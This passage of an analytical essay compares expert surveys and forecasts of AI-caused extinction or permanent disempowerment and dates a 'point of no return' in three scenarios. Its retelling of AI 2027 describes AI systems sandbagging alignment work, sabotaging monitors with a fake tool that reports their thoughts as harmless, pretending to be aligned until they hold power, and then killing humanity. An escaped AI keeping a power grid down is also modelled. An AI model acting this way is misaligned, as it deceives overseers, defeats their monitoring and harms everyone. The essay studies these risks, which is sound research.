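A third group did answer a question about permanence. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and the answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

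Even so, these people were not all estimating the same thing, because "permanent" specified how long the loss had to last but left open what people had to lose. One did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's were left. Another put the probability of extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but thought such a future might not be bad.

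The attendees' figures are high partly because people who already worry about these risks go to such meetings. The effect was even larger at a public event at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5 per cent and the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a median of 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Harvard audience had chosen to come, but the organisers had also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development to the question and offered probability ranges instead of a blank space, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

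Surveying AI researchers instead does not remove the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many of them know little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who know the least are also the least worried. To isolate the effect of wording, survey designers have to randomly assign differently worded questions to members of the same group.

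### Four wordings put to the same researchers

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results. Each respondent answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also answered a general question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

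| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

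The answers in the first and third rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. No respondent gave inconsistent answers, because each saw only one of the two questions. But chance is unlikely to explain the inconsistency, since the 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5 and 10 per cent. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

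The mean in the last row is also oddly low. That question assumes that very capable AI will exist, and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment, both of which should raise the mean. Respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them to give the good ones some probability. Some may also have thought disempowerment bad but not extremely bad.

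Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how these questions were framed. The third row supports that criticism, since a few extra words doubled the median. It is harder to argue that worried researchers produced the result by answering more often than others, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median was still 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of such machines.

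None of the wordings separates extinction from disempowerment, so an answer of 10 per cent could mean 9 per cent for extinction and 1 per cent for disempowerment, or the reverse.

### Catastrophe, extinction and collapse

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast catastrophe and extinction separately. Catastrophe was defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their figures. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The table gives the median forecasts for AI, taken from a summary by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the medians for all causes, taken from *Announcing "Forecasting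 Existential Risks"*.

| By 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| From AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| From any cause, according to experts | 20% | 6% |
| From any cause, according to superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The AI experts' probability estimate is about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

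A follow-up in 2023 brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. At the end of the project, the median concerned participant gave AI a 20 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 per cent.

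This definition is much clearer than "permanent", but it leaves out permanent disempowerment. One reader thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes we should expect from AI takeover, because AI systems in power would probably expand the economy and keep some people alive. The researchers replied that they had first tried something closer to Ord's definition, but could not find a satisfactory way to decide whether a dystopia was unrecoverable.

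When the question covered a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, most of the disagreement disappeared. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent. These outcomes included the population falling by half and very low well-being, neither of which has to be permanent. The two groups therefore agreed more about whether AI would eventually do severe harm than about whether it would end civilisation this century.

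### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

An assessor can break the probability into parts instead of asking for a single total. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had happened, to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
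| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
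| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth step covers the whole question of recovery. In 60 per cent of the cases that reach it, people either stop the systems before losing power or get their power back, and the estimate doesn't distinguish the two. One early reviewer thought the systems would be much easier to correct than Carlsmith assumed, which would lower the probability at this step.

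The sixth step makes explicit a value judgement that most surveys leave to the respondent. Someone who thought half of all permanent disempowerments would leave humanity with most of its potential could replace the 95 per cent with 50 per cent, which would lower the total to 2.7 per cent.

Carlsmith's estimate is sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps raises it from 5 to 12 per cent. He raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in 2022. The steps also cover only AI systems that seek power, so the estimate leaves out a war fought with AI weapons or a slow loss of human influence to systems that never sought power.

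### Christiano's overlapping outcomes

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 per cent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years. The three figures can't be added, because the first two overlap and the third includes both.

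| | Most people die | Most people survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover, but an irreversibly damaged future | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

The 15 per cent covers outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo. More than half of the total therefore comes from futures in which most people survive.

Christiano counts every takeover as irreversible, although people might reverse one and the future it led to might not be terrible. The breakdown also counts every case in which most people die without a takeover. When a reader asked what "dying" meant, Christiano said that "most" meant more than half, and admitted to having imprecisely treated such a disaster as about as likely as extinction. If humanity recovered in two-thirds of those cases, their probability would fall from 9 per cent to 3, and the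 total from 46 per cent to 40.

In the same discussion, Christiano said the figures already took into account people's efforts to prevent a takeover, and he put the probability at about 50 per cent if nobody made such efforts. He warned that his answers changed from day to day, and asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure.

### Four mistakes in reading and comparing estimates

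Many published estimates don't specify what would count as recovery. People in the field often report their "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a doomsday scenario. Some mean human extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If an estimate's definition of doom doesn't settle whether a collapse followed by full recovery 200 years later would count, the estimate may mix permanent and recoverable losses.

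Leaving out a time limit affects some forecasters' answers more than others'. After the tournament, its organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction was then 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200, while the experts' median rose only from 6 to 7 per cent. A superforecaster asked for a probability without a date could have given either figure. Christiano sets a clear limit of ten years after powerful AI, but readers can't compare his estimate with a forecast for 2100 unless they also know when he expects powerful AI.

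Humanity could also survive a catastrophe without ever recovering, so the probability of extinction can understate the probability of a permanent loss. In the tournament, AI experts gave a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 3 per cent chance of extinction. These figures imply that at least 5,000 people would survive three catastrophes in four, but not that humanity would recover. If half of those surviving populations never recovered, the chance of a permanent loss would be 7.5 per cent (3 plus half of 9).

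Finally, people compare figures that measure different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) introduces a list of individual estimates with the researchers' 14.4 per cent, which it calls extinction risk, although their question also included disempowerment. The list gives 46 per cent for Christiano, but his estimate of the probability that most people die was 20 per cent. The paper warns that definitions of "doom" vary and that many experts give no timeframe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100 and compares it with a forecast of 5 per cent from the prediction site Metaculus. Ord's figure also includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, so some of the threefold difference may come from what each figure counts rather than from disagreement about the risk.

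Even careful comparisons can group estimates of different outcomes. Hadshar's table lists Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate for disempowerment in the row for extinction. It lists the 14 per cent from Carlsmith's fourth step in the row for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, though that step requires no deaths. The notes explain Carlsmith's steps, but anyone who copies only the numbers will leave that explanation out.

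### A model question

The following question avoids these faults:

*What is the probability that, before 2100, the actions of AI systems, or of people using them, will leave the world in a state where no plan open to all its governments acting together has at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to recovery? Recovery means that by 3100, whatever the cause, at least a million humans make their own laws and can shut down any AI system that affects them, without needing its permission.*

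The question's second sentence sets the criterion for recovery. The question therefore covers extinction, permanent AI rule (however comfortable) and a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to control everyone else. It excludes a war that kills billions if the survivors still govern themselves. Survivors who could never rebuild industry would also count as having recovered, so someone worried about collapse would need to add a condition, such as the $1 trillion of yearly output that Rosenberg and colleagues used.

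The actor is all governments acting together. The word "plan" refers only to what they could still do at the time, but the probability depends on what they will have done by then. An expert who thinks governments could easily prevent a takeover, but expects them to argue until it is too late, should therefore give a high probability.

The threshold is the 10 per cent chance of recovery. Everyone answering has to use the same one, or nobody can compare their answers.

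The question needs two dates. The last chance to avoid an unrecoverable outcome has to disappear before 2100, even if the disaster itself comes later. Recovery can take until 3100, so that a slow return to self-government still counts as recovery. If 2100 were the limit for both, a takeover in 2095 that people were certain to reverse by 2110 would count as unrecoverable.

Nobody can check the answers directly, because a chance of recovery can't be observed. The tournament's organisers had a similar problem with their long-range questions, so they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. That encourages careful thought about other people's opinions, but it can't show who is right about AI.

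A researcher who uses the question should also ask experts how much of their probability comes from extinction. The researcher could test the question as AI Impacts tests its own, by having people think aloud as they answer, to check that they understand "plan" and "recovery" as intended. The researcher could also give a randomly chosen half of the experts a threshold of 1 per cent instead of 10. If the two halves gave about the same answers, either the experts expect the chance of recovery to disappear quickly or they are ignoring the threshold. The researcher might be able to tell which from what they say while thinking aloud.

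## Dating the point of no return in three published scenarios

A written scenario sets out its events in order, so an assessor can see which event each test identifies as the point of no return. This is harder with a survey answer, which doesn't show which events the expert had in mind. The three published scenarios cover very different losses: a fast AI takeover, a blackout that people can repair, and a slow loss of human influence.

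### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The takeover scenario comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it races a Chinese rival. By September 2027 OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. An older model finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves some of their work on alignment, as though the copies had been putting part of their ability into sabotaging it.

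In October a whistleblower leaks the staff's concerns. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the race ending begins. In November Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain puts it to work inside the company. By December Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders.

In 2028 Agent-5 directs the building of factories in special economic zones, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems replace themselves with a joint successor, under a peace deal that serves the AI systems' interests. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

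The story also has a slowdown ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Only two of the ten members have to change their votes for this to happen. OpenBrain then cuts the link between the copies of Agent-4, catches them telling contradictory lies and shuts them down.

### Four candidate dates, from the vote to the deaths

Suppose recovery means that people make their own laws and can shut down any AI system without its permission, and the actor is the American government and OpenBrain acting together. The point of no return could seem to be the vote, the handover to Agent-5, the spread of AI-run industry or the deaths.

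Under the decision test, the point of no return is the October vote, but only for the researchers who want Agent-4 stopped. Before the vote, they need to persuade two more people. Afterwards they have "no recourse but to cross their fingers", although according to a footnote they keep looking for ways to catch misalignment. They have less influence than the contrast between the endings suggests, because slowing down might also fail. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo has called the slowdown ending a "terrifying path". If slowing down had a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome and racing on had 5 per cent (neither figure is in the story), changing the vote would raise the chance of a good outcome by 35 percentage points.

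The committee still has influence after the vote, since it could reverse its decision a week later. It also has new opportunities in November, when, before deploying Agent-5, OpenBrain debates whether it can control the model, and China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause.

The hand-over to Agent-5 in November is the point of no return only if recovery requires people to understand the system as well as to be able to stop it. Agent-5 sabotages the monitoring system and builds a fake tool that reports its thoughts as harmless, so the company can no longer find out whether its AI is aligned. But people don't need to know that to switch it off. In the story, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December but holds back because people could still likely "pull the plug".

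Kokotajlo and colleagues give their own date, December 2027, which they say was probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. They define the point of no return by probability but don't state a threshold. The exact threshold hardly matters if people could "likely" pull the plug in December and had no plausible chance from January, because their chance then fell from above 50 per cent to below about 10 per cent.

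That is a surprisingly steep fall, given that the robot factories come later. The officials' relationship with Agent-5 changes first. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Hardly anyone would order it shut down in early 2028, though such an order might still work.

Whether this reluctance counts as an obstacle can move the date by almost two years. If the officials can no longer decide against Agent-5's advice, the point of no return falls in early 2028, close to the authors' date. If they could but don't want to, shutdown remains an available action, and the feasibility test gives a later date. The story fits the later date better. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and officials "almost always" agree, which suggests that they could refuse. Kokotajlo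 also told Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, that the systems wait until they have enough "hard power" to stop pretending. If the systems still need more power, people probably still have some means of resisting.

The spread of AI-run industry removes those means. By late 2029 everyone in the story knows that the AI systems would completely overpower people in a conflict. Under the feasibility test, the point of no return therefore falls between early 2028 and late 2029, and the story isn't detailed enough to narrow it further.

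None of the tests puts the point of no return at the deaths in mid-2030. Even if recovery means only human survival, the last chance came earlier, because by late 2029 nobody could have stopped the attack. Someone who watched only living standards would have had no warning, because in late 2029 most diseases can be cured, poverty has ended, and people who have lost their jobs receive a luxurious basic income.

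All these dates are based on the assumption that OpenBrain could have shut Agent-4 down in October. If Agent-4 could have escaped a shutdown, the point of no return might have come before the committee voted. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, differs from *AI 2027* on this assumption and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind it.

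### How the authors' forecasts stood in November 2026

The years are part of the story, and its authors' forecasts have since moved both earlier and later. A month after publication, Kokotajlo told Douthat that 2028 was a better guess than 2027. By September 2025 his median had moved to 2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did.

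Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. If METR is right, AI is already speeding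 up research as much as it does five months later in the story.

These forecasts give dates for AI capabilities, but a point of no return also depends on how people respond. To estimate the second from the first, an assessor has to assume how much time separates them. In the story, AI reaches the level of a superhuman researcher in September 2027, and the last plausible chance ends about three months later. If AI reached that level in July 2027 and the gap stayed the same, the last plausible chance would end in October 2027. But the gap depends on a committee voting to race on and on officials coming to trust Agent-5, and a different vote could lengthen it indefinitely.

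### A blackout that people can recover from

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines a cyberattack in which people use AI to help them cause $100 billion of damage. To do that much damage, the attack would have to leave around 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. The attackers could either damage essential equipment or set off a cascading blackout and keep it going.

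This would become a loss of control if an escaped AI system carried out the second kind of attack on its own. The $100 billion blackout would score 75 on Apollo Research's scale, well inside the range for a bounded loss of control.

Recovery is still possible because people can disconnect the control rooms from the internet, delete the system and restart the power stations. The system also needs electricity, so it can't keep the grid down for long without endangering the computers it runs on. Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment and removal of the threat. The order matters because if engineers reconnected the control rooms to speed up repairs while a copy of the system was still running, that copy could cause another blackout.

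The following numbers are invented. Recovery means the American government and the power companies restore electricity to everyone within 90 days. Each attempt takes 15 days: five to isolate the control rooms and search for the system, and ten to restart the grid. Each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, regardless of earlier results, and a failed attempt ends in another blackout.

There is time for six attempts, so recoverability, R(t), starts at 99.6 per cent. The last attempt has to begin by day 75, when R(t) drops from 60 per cent to zero. The feasibility test gives day 75, and so does the probability test with a threshold of either 10 or 50 per cent. The decision test gives the same day for the government if the companies would certainly fail without its help. A threshold of 90 per cent gives day 45, because reaching it requires time for at least three attempts.

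Preparation changes these figures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. One lesson was that resilient infrastructure and response plans have to exist before the crisis begins. If nobody had planned how to isolate the control rooms, and engineers needed 60 days to work it out, they would have time for only two attempts, and R(t) would start at 84 per cent.

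Day 75 is a deadline for the government and has little to do with existential risk. If engineers restored the power on day 100, the government would have failed by its own criterion, and many people might have died, but humanity would have lost none of its long-run potential. If the criterion allowed a thousand years for recovery, the scenario would have no point of no return.

Recovery would become impossible if the AI system had a supply of electricity and spare parts that people could not cut off or destroy. Each blackout would then weaken people without weakening the system, which could undo every restart indefinitely. The government would also lose its most extreme option, which is to cut the power itself. In *AI 2027*, the factories of 2028 and 2029 give the AI systems such a supply.

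### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how institutions that no longer need people's work could stop serving them, but they don't say when this would happen, and it may have no single date. Benjamin Boudreaux, who has helped model the erosion of human agency, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment when we lose it". In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likewise says of losing control to very capable AI that "these are not sharp transitions". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks with separate causes.

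The earlier invented example, in which AI systems' capital grows by 20 per cent a year and people's by 10, shows how an interval arises. Suppose that AI systems hold a tenth of all capital at the start of 2030, and that parliaments acting together can stop people's share from falling by passing the 50 per cent tax. While AI systems control less than a fifth of all capital, parliaments have a 90 per cent chance of passing it. The chance then falls in a straight line to zero when AI systems control half.

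| AI systems' share of capital | Year | Chance that parliaments can still pass the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2039 | 90% |
| 33% | 2047 | 50% |
| 47% | 2053 | 10% |
| 50% | 2055 | 0% |

If self-government is the criterion and the tax is the only way back, the probability test puts the point of no return at 2047 with a 50 per cent threshold and 2053 with a 10 per cent threshold, while the feasibility test puts it at 2055. No event marks any of these years, so it is more accurate to give a range. Parliaments' chance of keeping control starts to fall in 2039 and is gone by 2055.

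Suppose a trade union's influence comes entirely from strikes, and AI systems take over its members' jobs by 2035. Under the decision test, the union reaches its point of no return about 20 years before the parliaments do.

Under other criteria for recovery, the point of no return has no date. An assessor who looks at living standards will find nothing to recover from, because people keep getting richer. The same is true of an assessor who asks only whether people can shut down any single AI system, if they still can in 2060. The loss is visible only under a criterion about who makes collective decisions.

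Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) uses a criterion of that kind. It says a future in which AI or a small group of unelected people controls humanity would not be good "even if we are materially well off". By that standard, the outcome would not be good if only a few owners still had command of the AI systems in 2055.

### The three results compared

In the following table, "authors" marks a judgement the scenario's authors make, "inferred" marks one drawn from events in their story, and "invented" marks a date that depends on numbers made up for the example.

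| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Blackout | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery means | People make their own laws and can shut down any AI system | Everyone has electricity again within 90 days | Elected institutions make collective decisions |
| Main actor | The American government and OpenBrain | The American government and power companies | Parliaments acting together |
| Feasibility test | Early 2028 to late 2029 (inferred) | Day 75 (invented) | 2055 (invented) |
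| Probability test, 10% threshold | End of December 2027 (authors' date, inferred threshold) | Day 75 (invented) | 2053 (invented) |
| Decision test | October 2027, for the worried researchers (inferred) | Day 75, for the government (invented) | 2035, for a trade union (invented) |
| Date or interval | October 2027 to late 2029 | Day 75 | 2035 to 2055 |
| Verdict | Existential: everyone dies (authors) | Recoverable, even if people miss the deadline (inferred) | Existential (authors), if self-government is a large part of humanity's potential |

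The tests give the same date for the blackout because the chance of recovery drops to zero at once and the actor is the same in each test. In the other two scenarios the dates differ by years, mostly because the decision test concerns a weaker actor. The researchers in *AI 2027* lose their influence up to two years before recovery becomes impossible for everyone, and the trade union loses its influence 20 years before the parliaments do.

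The choice of threshold affects the date much less than the choice of actor. Raising the threshold from 10 to 50 per cent makes no difference to the date in the blackout scenario and almost none in *AI 2027*, but it moves the date for gradual disempowerment by six years. Assumptions about speed can move the date further. If the AI systems' capital grew by 30 per cent a year instead of 20, parliaments' last chance would come in 2043 instead of 2055.

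The choice of recovery criterion affects the date most, because under some criteria a scenario has no point of no return. The blackout has none if the deadline for recovery is a thousand years away, and gradual disempowerment has none if recovery is judged by living standards. *AI 2027* is less sensitive to the criterion because it ends in extinction, which fails every criterion that requires living humans. An assessor with limited time should therefore decide which actions are available before dating a scenario like *AI 2027*, and what counts as recovery before dating a gradual one.
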